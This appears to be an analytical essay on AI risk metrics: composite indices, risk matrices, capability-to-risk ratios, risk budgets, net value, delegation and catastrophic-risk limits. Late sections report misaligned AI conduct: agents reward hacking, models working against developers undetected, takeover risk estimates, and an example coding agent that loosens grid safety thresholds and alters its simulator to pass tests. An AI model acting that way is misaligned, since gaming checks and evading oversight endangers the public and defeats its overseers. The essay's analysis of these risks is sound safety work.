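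Reporting the index separately for each domain makes it much more informative. xAI's Grok became sharply riskier on loss of control, and Tencent's Hunyuan on biology. An average over the four domains could have made these two look alike, though they need different safeguards. The domains have also diverged since then. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The platform had moved to a new version in July, so the new figures are comparable with those from 2025 only if both versions calculate the index in the same way.

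The same questions about weights arise within each domain. For example, two benchmarks measure how often models refuse harmful requests about biology. On one, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the requests, and on the other only 15% did. A developer's score would depend on how much weight each test gets.

The choice between points and percentages could decide which trend in the cyber benchmarks looks more alarming. In one year, the top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on a test of knowledge about cyberattacks and from 25 to 40 on CyBench, the set of hacking puzzles. The knowledge score rose more in points (19 versus 15), but the CyBench score rose more in percentage terms (60% versus 28%).

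Combining capability and safety in one index also hides whether a model's risk comes from high capability or weak safeguards. Suppose an index multiplied a model's dangerous capability by the share of harmful requests it answers. A strong model that scores 90 on capability and answers 40% of harmful requests would get 36, and so would a weak model that scores 45 and answers 80%. If a jailbreak made both answer every harmful request, the strong model would rise to 90 and the weak one only to 45. On Concordia AI's separate scores, reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. A combined index wouldn't show that their higher risk came from capability.

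The platform's second tool, the Risk Pareto Frontier, uses no weights. It consists of the models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score, and most of them are reasoning models. It picks out the most worrying models, so it is nearly the opposite of the Pareto frontier a designer would use to find the best ones. The most capable model is always on both frontiers, regardless of its Safety Score, because no other model has a higher Capability Score.

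A model can have the lowest total on a composite risk index and still be worse than a competitor on a particular hazard. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest on a dashboard's risk index, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called it the "current safest frontier model". That may have been right, but the total alone doesn't show that it was safest on every hazard.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists each hazard separately. In November 2026 it gave Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% for chemical weapons, 6.2% for biological weapons and 8.0% for reward hacking. The average, 6.6%, is hard to interpret because the first two figures are the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, while the third is the share of ordinary task runs in which the agent cheated.

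### Scores that put harms in the wrong order

Many organisations grade each hazard on a short scale and combine the grades, instead of estimating probabilities and damages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one AI developer's policy, which multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a risk score from 1 to 64. The risk analyst Tony Cox criticises risk matrices, the grids that combine grades for likelihood and severity, mainly because a smaller risk can get a higher score than a larger one.

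Suppose, for example, that a hazard's likelihood scores 1 if it is below 0.1% a month, 2 up to 1%, 3 up to 10% and 4 above that. Its severity scores 1 if it is below $10,000, 2 up to $100,000, 3 up to $1 million and 4 above that. Observability is the same for all three hazards, so it can be left out.

| Hazard | Monthly chance | Damage | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of wrong payments | 11% | $110,000 | 4 × 3 = 12 | $12,100 |
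| Data leak | 9% | $900,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $81,000 |
| Attack spreading to other firms | 0.5% | $500 million | 2 × 4 = 8 | $2.5 million |

The scores rank the hazards in the exact reverse order of their expected losses. The hazard with the lowest score has over 200 times the expected loss of the one with the highest. This is partly because everything within a band gets the same grade, and the top band has no upper limit, so $500 million of damage gets the same 4 as $1.1 million.

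Narrower bands would help, but multiplying the grades is also wrong. Each band here starts at ten times the level of the one before, so the grades behave like logarithms and should be added to represent the product of the underlying quantities. A hazard with grades 1 and 4 has roughly the same expected loss as one with grades 2 and 3, but they score 4 and 6. The scores are least reliable when common harms are small and rare harms are large, as with a lot of AI risk, because one grade is then high when the other is low.

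Cox has also criticised systems that rank hazards or remedies one at a time, because they ignore overlap. Say a company can afford two of three safeguards. One monitor would prevent $100,000 of expected damage and a second would prevent $90,000, but they catch mostly the same failures and would prevent only $110,000 together. A limit on payments would prevent $60,000 of expected damage that neither monitor would. If the company works down the ranking, it buys both monitors, although the first monitor and the payment limit would together prevent $160,000.

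Estimating expected loss directly avoids the trouble with grades, if someone can make the estimates. It doesn't avoid the trouble with weights.

### Stating the weights and testing them

Defenders of a single score can fairly reply that every choice implies weights anyway. If a company values coding and biology equally and picks design B over design A on instinct, it is acting as if biological risk counts less than 1.32 times as much as cyber risk. Writing the weights down lets other people see them and object, which they can't do when a committee relies on its general impression.

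This is right about the need to be explicit, but it doesn't show that any particular weights are correct. It is better to try a range of weights and see whether the winning design changes. The table shows which design has the higher ratio as both judgements vary.

| | Biological risk counts half as much as cyber risk | Equally | Twice as much | Three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding counts half as much as biology | B | B | A | A |
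| Equally | B | B | A | A |
| Twice as much | B | Tie | A | A |
| Three times as much | B | A | A | A |

The value placed on coding changes the winner only in the column where the two risks count equally. If the company's managers agree that biological harm is at least twice as bad as cyber harm, they can pick A without agreeing on how useful each skill is. If they disagree about the harms, the harms are what they need to discuss. Some comparisons don't need a table. For example, a design with scores of 55 and 65 and the same risks as B would rank below B under any positive weights.

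Readers can do some of this with a published scorecard. The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine AI companies and lets users set how much capability counts and choose between worst-case and average scores. In one view, where higher scores are safer, xAI has 59.6 and the Chinese company Z.ai has 59.3. xAI leads by 2.6 points on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If that area has a quarter of the weight in a simple weighted average, Z.ai must be about half a point ahead on the rest, and reducing the area's weight below about 15% would reverse the order. Anthropic's lead over Mistral, 73.5 to 17.9, is much harder to explain by the choice of weights.

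An evaluator who wants a particular design to win can test only a narrow range of weights, and one who tests every possible weight may find that hardly any ranking holds for all of them. Changing the weights also leaves the formula itself untested. If the formula is a weighted average, the agent with access to both email and payments will look too safe in every cell of the table, so the evaluator has to look for dangerous combinations separately.

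Some choices don't imply weights. For example, a company might refuse any design with a biological risk above 3, which rules out B. No fixed weight in the ratio would have the same effect, because a large enough gain in B's capability would always put it back in first place.

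## Choosing between a ratio, a risk budget and net value

A company that refuses any design with a biological risk above 3 is applying a risk budget. In the Delegation Risk Framework, Gooen tells designers to find the most capable system within a risk budget, "or equivalently" the one with the highest ratio of capability to risk. But the two rules led to different choices among the invoice agents, and they do so again among Gooen's research assistants. In the illustrative figures, the monolithic agent has a capability of 35 and a monthly risk of $10,000, the pipeline has 8 and $500, and human review has 4.5 and $100.

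Human review has the highest ratio regardless of what the designer needs or how much risk they would accept. Under a risk budget, the best choice depends on the size of the budget. The pipeline is the most capable design within $1,000 a month, and the monolithic agent is the most capable within $10,000 a month.

Net value gives a third way to choose. The designer decides what a point of capability is worth and subtracts the expected loss:

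net value = capability × value per point − expected loss

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest ratio | Human review |
| Most capability for at most $300 of risk | Human review |
| Most capability for at most $1,000 | Pipeline |
| Most capability for at most $10,000 | Monolithic agent |
| Highest net value at $50 a point | Human review |
| Highest net value at $200 a point | Pipeline |
| Highest net value at $400 a point | Monolithic agent |

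Gooen also offers a version of net value, which is effective capability minus delegation risk. But capability is in points and risk is in dollars, so the subtraction only works if a point is worth $1. At that rate, the three assistants have net values of −$95.50, −$492 and −$9,965, so the best decision is to use none of them.

Gooen's practical advice relies mostly on budgets. The site's *5-Minute Introduction* describes a bot that answers questions from a company's documents. Its three components carry $56 of risk a month against a budget of $500, and the verdict is "Ship it", with no capability score. *Capability-Trust Tradeoff* advises designers to choose a point on the Pareto frontier that fits both their needs and their budget. Even the table that ranks the research assistants by ratio has a column on when each is best. It sensibly recommends the monolithic agent to people who need maximum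 capability and trust the agent, although choosing by ratio would favor a different design.

A company that applied Gooen's suggested budgets to an internal research tool would choose the pipeline, so it wouldn't end up with human review either. The site's *Quick Reference* proposes $50,000 to $100,000 a year for an internal tool. The monolithic agent's $120,000 a year is over that limit, and the pipeline's $6,000 is well within it.

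A budget can also apply to parts of a system. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as expected harm and divide it among a system's data, hardware and models, each with its own allowance. The system passes if its total risk is within the total budget. Suppose the allowances are $200 for data, $100 for hardware and $700 for models, and the actual risks are $400, $50 and $500. The system passes with a total of $950 against a budget of $1,000, even though the risk from its data is twice the allowance. A designer who cares about the individual limits has to enforce each one. A budget only determines which systems are acceptable, so the designer still needs a measure of capability to choose among them.

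### The price of the next step

The incremental ratio is the extra risk of moving from one assistant to the next, divided by the extra capability gained. It shows where the choice with the highest net value changes from one assistant to the next.

| Step | Extra capability | Extra monthly risk | Incremental ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant to human review | 4.5 | $100 | $22 per point |
| Human review to pipeline | 3.5 | $400 | $114 per point |
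| Pipeline to monolithic agent | 27 | $9,500 | $352 per point |

If a point is worth less than about $22 a month, none of the assistants is worth using. Human review is best up to about $114, the pipeline from there to about $352, and the monolithic agent above that.

If a point is worth $300, the monolithic agent has a net value of $500 a month and the pipeline has a net value of $1,900. The agent's average risk is $286 per point, which could easily mislead someone into choosing it because it is below $300. That average is low mostly because it includes capability that the pipeline would have provided with much less risk.

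The same calculation settles the choice between the invoice agents. The general agent handles 30 more invoices out of every 100 and causes $400 more damage a month. If the company receives 100 invoices a month, the added damage is $13.33 per extra invoice. If it receives 1,000 and the damage estimates are the same, the added damage is $1.33 per extra invoice. If each correct invoice saves $5 of staff time, the narrow agent is better at 100 invoices a month and the general agent is better at 1,000. The narrow agent's ratio is twice the general agent's in both cases, because multiplying the workload by ten multiplies both numerators by ten.

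Health economists have dealt with this problem for decades, because health services often have to choose one version of a treatment. *Mutually Exclusive Interventions in the Cost-Effectiveness Bookshelf* (Siverskog and Henriksson, 2020) gives an example with 11 treatments for three groups of 1,000 patients. Each group can have only one treatment, and the budget is $700,000. The unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is equivalent to a year in full health.

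If the health service gave each group the treatment with the lowest average cost per QALY, it would spend $400,000 and gain 27,000 QALYs. If it instead kept paying for the upgrade with the lowest incremental cost per QALY until the money ran out, it would gain 38,000. Choosing by average cost leaves $300,000 unspent, just as RACAP leaves most of a $10,000 risk budget unused.

Averages are also a poor guide to which upgrade to buy. Treatment M, for the third group, is a better upgrade than treatment D, for the first group, even though M costs $25 per QALY on average and D costs about $21. The first group already has a cheaper treatment, and upgrading it to D costs $40 for each additional QALY, compared with $29 for upgrading the third group to M. A service that gave up M to pay for D would lose 2,000 QALYs.

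Governments have similar trouble with benefit-cost ratios. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists "continued over-emphasis" on these ratios as a problem in British public spending decisions. The Treasury says it doesn't simply rank projects with different objectives by ratio.

An incremental ratio can be the same for a good upgrade and a bad one. Suppose one upgrade adds 3.5 points and removes $400 of risk, while another removes 3.5 points and adds $400 of risk. Both have an incremental ratio of −$114 per point, even though the first improves both capability and risk and the second worsens both. Net value is positive for the first and negative for the second. Paulden (2020), in *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit*, calls incremental ratios unnecessary because net benefit can replace them.

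Uncertainty makes the difference between the two larger. The economist Brendon Andrews finds that regulators may make mistakes when they see ambiguous evidence as a ratio instead of as net benefit. One way this could happen is through averaging. Say the pipeline adds $400 of risk over human review, and the extra capability is equally likely to be 0.5 points or 6.5. The incremental ratio is either $800 or about $62 per point, and the average of those is $431. Somebody who values a point at $200 might reject the pipeline on that basis. The change in net value is either −$300 or +$900, for an average gain of $300, so the pipeline is the better choice. (Dividing the average extra risk by the average extra capability gives $114, which also leads to the right decision.)

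The advantage of the incremental ratio is that a committee only has to agree on whether a point of capability is worth more or less than $114, even if it never agrees on the exact value.

### The rules on a chart

On a graph with risk on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, a design's capability-to-risk ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to its point. The design with the steepest line therefore has the highest ratio. For the research assistants, this is human review, in the bottom left corner.

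On a plot with risk on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, a risk budget is a vertical line. The designer rules out every design to the right of it and picks the highest one that remains. For net value, the designer draws parallel lines whose slope depends on the price of a point of capability. If a point is worth $200, each line rises by one point for every $200 of risk, because the gain in capability offsets the added risk. The best design is on the highest line that touches a design.

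The design with the highest capability-to-risk ratio need not be the best one under a risk budget or by net value. It can even be useless. Suppose designers can choose any level of risk, and capability equals the square root of risk in dollars. The ratio then rises as risk falls, so maximizing it pushes designers toward a system with almost no capability.

| Monthly risk | Capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
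| $10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| $100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| $1 | 1 | 1 |
| $0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |

If capability is zero at zero risk and rises with risk at a diminishing rate, the capability-to-risk ratio is highest for a system with almost no risk and almost no capability. Each additional unit of risk adds less capability than the average unit before it, so the ratio falls as the system becomes more capable.

Maximizing net value gives a sensible answer on the same curve. Someone who values a point at $50 should accept $625 of risk for 25 points, where one more dollar of risk adds a dollar's worth of capability. A designer with a risk budget accepts as much risk as the budget allows.

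Real designs may not follow such a curve all the way down to zero risk. Any connection to a company's email might bring some risk before the system does anything useful. If the first $100 of risk added no capability and capability then followed the square root of the rest, the best ratio would be at $200 of risk and 10 points. This is a more reasonable system, but its size depends entirely on the $100 of fixed risk, so a hospital that valued a point at $500 and a hobbyist who valued it at $25 would get the same recommendation.

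A minimum level of capability would rule out the useless designs. Gooen's full statement of the designer's problem includes a minimum level of agency for the task and requires the system's authority to stay within its intended scope. Even with a minimum, the ratio and a risk budget can still lead to different choices. If the research assistant needed a capability of at least 4, human review would still have the highest ratio, but the pipeline would still be the most capable design under a $1,000 budget.

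### Designs that no weighting selects

Net value with a fixed price per point is a weighted sum, and weighted sums can miss designs that a budget would find. Take three designs with invented scores:

| Design | Capability | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Large | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |

All three designs are on the Pareto frontier. With a risk budget of 5, the medium design is the best available, because the large one exceeds the budget and the small one is less capable.

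If a point of capability is worth w units of risk, the medium design beats the small one when 5w − 4 > 2w − 1, or w > 1. It beats the large one when 5w − 4 > 10w − 6, or w < 0.4. No value of w meets both conditions, so no weighting picks the medium design. The small design is best below w = 0.625, and the large one is best above it. The medium design doesn't have the highest ratio either.

The incremental ratios show why. Going from small to medium adds 1 unit of risk per point, but going from medium to large adds only 0.4. Anyone who accepts the first upgrade at that ratio should also accept the second. Health economists call options like the medium design "extendedly dominated". Two of the 11 treatments in the health example are extendedly dominated, and Siverskog and Henriksson leave them out of the order in which a health service should buy upgrades.

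Leaving them out makes sense there because Siverskog and Henriksson assume that a health service can give a treatment to only some of the patients in a group. Similarly, a company might send 60% of its tasks to the large design and 40% to the small one. If capability and risk are both proportional to the share of tasks each design handles, this mix has a capability of 6.8 and a risk of 4. The medium design has the same risk but a capability of only 5.

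Laska, Meisner and Siegel (1997) defend average ratios in *The usefulness of average cost‐effectiveness ratios* by showing that a treatment is extendedly dominated exactly when some mixed treatment has a smaller average ratio of cost to effect. A mix with the medium design's capability of 5 would carry 2.875 units of risk, or 0.575 per point, compared with the medium design's 0.8. Average ratios can therefore identify an extendedly dominated design if the comparison includes a suitable mixture, but a plain ranking of the three designs doesn't include any.

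Mixing designs doesn't always work. A company can't run 60% of a payment system's access controls, and one large agent with the company's passwords may be nearly as dangerous at 60% of the workload as at 100%. The choice then depends on what the budget of 5 represents. If it is a real limit, perhaps because greater losses would bankrupt the company, the medium design is the right choice and the weighted sum is wrong. If it is only a rough way of saying that risk is bad, the company should question the budget, since one more unit of risk would allow the large design, which has twice the capability.

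### When a ratio is sound

The capability-to-risk ratio is highest for the least risky of several equally capable designs, or the most capable of several equally risky ones. Every sensible rule would select the same design, so using the ratio in these cases does no harm but adds nothing.

A company may be able to run as many copies of a system as it likes, with benefits and risks that add up across copies. A risk budget of $10,000 a month would then allow one monolithic agent, 20 pipelines or 100 human-review assistants, with total capabilities of 35, 160 and 450 respectively. Gooen's "equivalently" is correct under these conditions, because total capability equals the ratio multiplied by the budget.

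But the benefits of running more copies only add up if there is enough separate work for them. A hundred assistants could each summarise a paper for a different person, but they wouldn't necessarily manage one research project that needs a single system to plan, search and write over several weeks. If the design relies on human review, a hundred assistants would also need a lot of reviewers.

Ratios can also help a company divide one risk budget among systems that do different jobs, if their benefits are measured in a common unit such as hours saved. The company adopts the system with the highest ratio, then the next highest, until the budget runs out. Siverskog and Henriksson describe the same procedure for independent treatments, such as a cancer drug and a drug that lowers cholesterol, where paying for one doesn't rule out the other.

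Even then, the systems have to be small compared with the budget. Suppose a company will accept $1,000 of risk and is considering three tools:

| Tool | Hours saved | Risk | Hours per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 60 | $600 | 0.100 |
| Scheduling | 45 | $500 | 0.090 |
| Bookkeeping | 44 | $500 | 0.088 |

Translation has the best ratio, but choosing it leaves only $400, which isn't enough for either of the others. The company would then save 60 hours. If it skipped translation and took the other two, it would save 89.

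Finance has a well-known ratio that does work for choosing a single option. The Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe, is

Sharpe ratio = (expected return − risk-free return) / volatility

The risk-free return is what an investor could earn from an asset such as short-term government bonds. Volatility is the standard deviation of an investment's returns. Suppose the risk-free return is 2%. A cautious fund is expected to return 6% with 5% volatility, for a Sharpe ratio of 0.8. A bold fund is expected to return 10% with 16% volatility, for a ratio of 0.5.

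An investor who wants high returns can still use the cautious fund, by borrowing at 2% and putting 3.2 times their own money into it. Volatility rises to 16%, the same as the bold fund's, and the expected return rises to 2% + 3.2 × 4%, or 14.8%. An investor who wants less risk can put half their money in the cautious fund and lend out the rest at 2%, for a 4% return with 2.5% volatility. Borrowing and lending change the return above 2% and the volatility by the same factor, so the Sharpe ratio stays at 0.8. The investor can therefore choose the fund with the best ratio and decide separately how much risk to take.

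But an investor who needs a 10% return and can't borrow has to choose the bold fund, despite its lower ratio.

AI designers are usually in a similar position. They can often do the equivalent of lending by giving a system less work. The equivalent of borrowing would be to scale human review up from 4.5 points to 35. If copies simply added up, this would take about 7.8 copies and $778 of risk, far less than the monolithic agent's $10,000. But for most tasks, nobody knows how to scale up this way. If eight weak assistants can't do what one strong agent does, someone who needs that work done can't use them instead, however good their ratio is.

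Unlike a budget check, the ranking by ratio stays the same if every risk estimate is too low by the same factor. Suppose the true risks of the research assistants are ten times Gooen's figures. Human review would still have the highest ratio, but the pipeline would carry $5,000 of risk and no longer fit within a $1,000 budget. The incremental ratios would also rise tenfold, so a designer using net value could make the wrong choice too. However, a budget requires much less from the capability measure. The designer only needs to know which of two systems is more capable, while net value requires meaningful differences between scores and the ratio requires a true zero.

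### Comparing designs at equal capability

Another approach is to set a level of capability before comparing designs. Some people who worry about advanced AI would first set a ceiling at the most capability that developers can safely handle, then ask which design reaches a permitted level most safely. They object to comparisons that assume a high level of capability from the start, because avoiding that level may matter more than how developers reach it.

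This approach helps with a question that ratios confuse, which is whether reinforcement learning makes models more dangerous. Suppose, with invented scores, that developers have three options:

| Model | Capability | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 10 | 4.00 |
| Small model with reinforcement learning | 70 | 25 | 2.80 |
| Large model without it | 70 | 40 | 1.75 |

Reinforcement learning makes the small model riskier and lowers its ratio, but it is also the less risky way to reach a capability of 70. Whether it is "bad for safety" depends on whether we compare models with the same pretraining or models with the same capability. With a ceiling of 50, only the small model is allowed, so the choice doesn't depend on which comparison we use.

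People dispute whether the figures really look like this. Supporters of the smaller model point out that it has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, so people can check it. For example, a large model might answer an arithmetic problem immediately, while a small model that is equally good at arithmetic works through the steps. Researchers can change one of those steps, and if the answer changes too, that is some evidence that the small model really uses its written reasoning. Critics reply that rewarding a model for solving problems also teaches it to plan and perhaps to deceive, and that its written reasoning may stop reflecting how it reaches its answers. In the argument over perplexity, Kaplan also expected smaller models with more reinforcement learning to be less safe.

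Comparing systems at equal capability doesn't require a scale with a true zero, because the designer only has to establish that two systems are about equally capable. This can still be hard when a model's score depends on the test setup, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did, because the designer could match it with quite different competitors depending on the setup used.

Limiting how much work a strong system does can't replace a ceiling on its capability. If the monolithic research assistant handled only 8/35 of its usual requests, it might deliver as much as the pipeline, but on each request it could still do everything it could do before, including whatever made it dangerous. A ceiling makes most sense when designers don't trust their risk estimates for powerful systems. Otherwise, it may exclude a strong system that is safe.

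### Deciding whether to delegate

All of these rules compare AI systems with each other, but a person can also choose not to use any of the systems. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* analyzes when a person should let an agent decide on their behalf. This depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and which options and problems it has access to (its reach).

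Delegating *every* decision to an agent requires complete trust in its expectations, even if it has the same values as the person delegating. If Alice delegates to Bob and learns that he expects an investment to return at least $100, she must also expect at least $100, and the same must hold for every other quantity and amount. If their values can differ, delegating every decision also requires near-perfect alignment. To delegate a particular kind of decision, Alice only has to expect better results with Bob than without him.

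The paper illustrates each property with boxes that contain a gain or a loss. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −$5, $3 or $8, or leave it shut. Opening it is worth $2 on average, so she would always open it. Bob gets to look in another box first, which rules out one of the three amounts, but he values every outcome at either $4 more or $3 less than Alice does. Going by the paper's list of outcomes, Alice would make about $1.92 on average if Bob decided, slightly less than if she decided herself, because she loses more from his different values than she gains from his information.

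In another example, the amounts are −$400, $25, $100 and $225. They average −$12.50, so Alice would leave the box shut and make nothing. Bob again gets to rule out one amount, but he minds large losses less than Alice does. He considers losing $400 only four times as bad as losing $25, so he sometimes opens a box she would want him to leave shut. His decisions would still earn her about $22.92 on average, so she should delegate to him for any fee below that.

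The paper sets Bob's fee at $50 and still concludes that Alice should delegate. This seems to be a mistake, because she would lose about $27 on average after paying him. The paper subtracts the fee from the contents of the boxes, which makes Bob's score worse when he opens a box and better by the same amount when he leaves one shut. He does each half the time, so the two effects cancel and the fee doesn't change his score. Comparing Alice's expected money with and without Bob gives the right answer.

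In the example about reach, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs. Alice has access to three boxes, worth $0.67 each on average if she opens only those worth opening. Bob has access to the same three and two better ones, which raises his average to $1.90. Alice should delegate for any fee up to about $1.23 a box, even though Bob is no better than she is at deciding. With enough reach, even a hostile agent could be worth using. If Bob's worst option paid $5 and Alice's best paid $2, she would be better off with him even if he tried to give her the worst result he could. Greater reach can also make things worse, for example if an agent enters high-stakes negotiations that a person would have avoided.

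This is net value measured against what the person would achieve alone, so the same agent can be worth using for one person and not for another. An experienced accountant might gain little from the general invoice agent, while a company with nobody to process invoices could gain a lot, yet both would calculate the same capability-to-risk ratio for it.

Alice could also learn from experience whether Bob is worth using. The paper describes a simple procedure in which she sometimes decides for herself and sometimes delegates, tracks the results, and gradually favours whichever works better. In preliminary simulations, this procedure settled on the better choice. It suits frequent decisions where mistakes do little harm, such as sorting invoices. Learning this way becomes harder to justify as the stakes rise, and for a one-off decision she has to rely on estimates.

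## Catastrophic harm, repeated deployment and absolute limits

Alice can learn by trial and error because a bad decision costs her a few dollars, but nobody can safely use that method to find out whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe, such as a deadly epidemic or a permanent loss of human control. A capability-to-risk ratio can also improve while a catastrophe becomes more likely.

Suppose a system has a capability of 10 and a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. An upgrade multiplies its capability by ten and its risk by five. The ratio rises from 100 points per percentage point of risk to 200, so a designer who follows the ratio installs the upgrade. After three such upgrades, the ratio is eight times its original value and the chance of catastrophe is 12.5% a year. There may be good reasons to accept the first upgrade, but the third improves the ratio by the same factor.

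### Many small risks

The danger also grows when people deploy more systems, even if no single system gets riskier. For n independent systems, each with a yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe,

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of a thousand AI systems has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing catastrophic harm in a year, their combined chance is about 1% a year, or 9.5% over ten years. To bring the combined risk down to 1 in 100,000 a year, each system would need a risk of about 1 in 100 million. A system's capability-to-risk ratio is the same whether it is the only one or one of a thousand.

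AI systems often don't fail independently, because many of them run on the same model. If all 1,000 systems shared a flaw and could only fail together, the chance of any failure in a year would be just 1 in 100,000, but all of them would fail at once. The expected number of failures is 0.01 a year whether the systems fail together or independently, but society might be able to cope with one failure and not with 1,000 at once.

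Other industries face the same problem when they choose the unit for a limit. Under US aviation rules, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A fleet that flew 10 million hours a year at that limit would have a 1% yearly chance of such a failure, and a fleet that flew twice as many hours would have about a 2% chance. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They now have a single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined, which is only slightly above the sum of the old limits.

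Discussion of AI tends to focus on how each company manages its own risks. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers* that society accepts the combined risk from all the companies. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if a company can count its competitors' expected systems as part of the baseline, its own system adds little risk, and every company can behave recklessly on the same reasoning.

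### A research assistant and a nuclear plant

The Delegation Risk Framework compares its three-part research assistant with a nuclear plant. It estimates the assistant's expected loss at about $8,000 a year. The plant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that costs $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year. Gooen calls the two losses roughly comparable and suggests that such comparisons can show whether spending on AI safety is proportionate.

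The $8,000 seems to be 12 times Gooen's monthly total of $671, which leaves out the $1,000 for buggy code. With the correct total of $1,671, the assistant's expected loss is about $20,000 a year, twice the plant's.

Gooen describes the nuclear figure, one in a million, as the target for damage to the reactor core. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, instead gives it as the US limit for a large release of radioactive material, and gives the limit for core damage as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The comparison works if $10 billion is the cost of a large release. If any core damage cost that much, a plant at the core-damage limit would have an expected loss of $1 million a year. Both limits are also the highest risk a regulator allows, whereas the assistant's figure is supposed to be an estimate of what will happen.

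Even with the right averages, the two risks are very different. Most of the assistant's expected loss comes from buggy code, which has a 5% chance each month of costing $20,000. The company has about a 46% chance of at least one such incident in a year, so it can plan for them. The worst single failure on Gooen's list for the assistant costs $1 million. The plant will almost certainly lose nothing this year, rather than its average of $10,000, but its worst accident would cost 10,000 times as much as the assistant's.

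### Measuring the worst cases

Finance has measures that focus on bad outcomes. Value at risk at 99% is the loss that a company will not exceed in 99% of periods. Expected shortfall at 99% is the average loss in the worst 1% of periods. Gooen's site lists expected shortfall as further reading, but RACAP uses the plain average.

The table shows these measures for the assistant with its verifier and for the plant, assuming that no two of the assistant's failures happen in the same month.

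| Loss per month | Research assistant | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $1,671 | $833 |
| Value at risk at 99% | $20,000 | $0 |
| Average in the worst 1% of months | $63,000 | $83,000 |
| Average in the worst 1 in 10,000 months | $109,000 | $8.3 million |
| Average in the worst 1 in a million months | $1 million | $833 million |

Value at risk makes the plant look completely safe, because an accident is much rarer than 1 month in 100. Expected shortfall counts the accident, but at 99% the two systems still look similar. It averages the $10 billion loss over the plant's worst 1% of months, and nothing happens in nearly all of them. If a system's only harm is one very rare catastrophe, its expected shortfall at 99% is 100 times its average loss, so ranking such systems by either measure gives the same order.

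The difference appears only with a much stricter cutoff. If two equally capable AI systems had these losses, a ratio based on the average would favour the one that resembles the plant, while a ratio based on the worst 1 in 10,000 months would favour the one that resembles the assistant, by a factor of about 76. But a stricter cutoff also makes the answer depend more on probabilities that nobody can test. For example, the assistant's $1 million in the last row depends entirely on Gooen's guess that it deploys malicious code in one month out of a million.

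### Losses that nobody can recover from

Averages are useful when gains in some cases can offset losses in others. Suppose an AI agent gives a company a 90% chance each year of growing by half and a 10% chance of going bankrupt. On average, companies that use the agent grow by 35% a year, and after 20 years their average size is about 400 times what it was. But 88% of them are bankrupt by then. An investor with shares in a thousand such companies might be delighted, while somebody who owns just one will probably lose it. Humanity is like the single owner. If people permanently lost control of advanced AI, no other civilisation's gains could make up for it.

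An evaluator could try to reflect this by giving catastrophe a very high harm score. If the score is finite, a large enough gain in capability can still outweigh any chance of catastrophe. If it is infinite, every system with any chance of catastrophe gets a ratio of zero, so a system with a one-in-a-billion chance ranks the same as one with a one-in-ten chance. A limit on the probability of catastrophe avoids both problems.

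Limits can also become stricter as the harm gets larger. A Dutch nuclear rule cited by Koessler and colleagues allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the allowed probability by a factor of 100, whereas a rule based on expected deaths would lower it by a factor of 10. Industries and countries set very different limits, with the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

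### When risk grows faster than capability

Risk rose more slowly than capability in the upgrade example, but misalignment risk may well rise faster than capability. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. More capable models are more likely to work against their developers undetected, partly because they can do more reasoning that nobody can read. People give these models more work and more freedom. The models are also better at causing damage if they try. If an upgrade doubled the chance of misalignment, the number of opportunities and the chance of success, the risk would rise eightfold.

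Redwood Research guesses that, at a company taking no special measures against misalignment, AI that makes AI research three times as fast would carry a risk as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The guess rises to 5% for AI that makes research ten times as fast and 25% for AI that fully automates it. From the first case to the second, the speed-up grows by a factor of 3.3 and the risk by a factor of 20, so the ratio of speed-up to risk falls to a sixth of its earlier value. These guesses are very uncertain, and the risk would be substantially lower if models kept reasoning in text that people can read.

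Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a very capable agent pursuing a consequentialist objective causes a catastrophe, while a random or simple agent is safe. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. In their setting, the designer fixes the objective in advance, and it only approximates what the designer wants.

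One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The designer scores it on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable agent loosens those thresholds, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score is excellent, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid both tricks after finding them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

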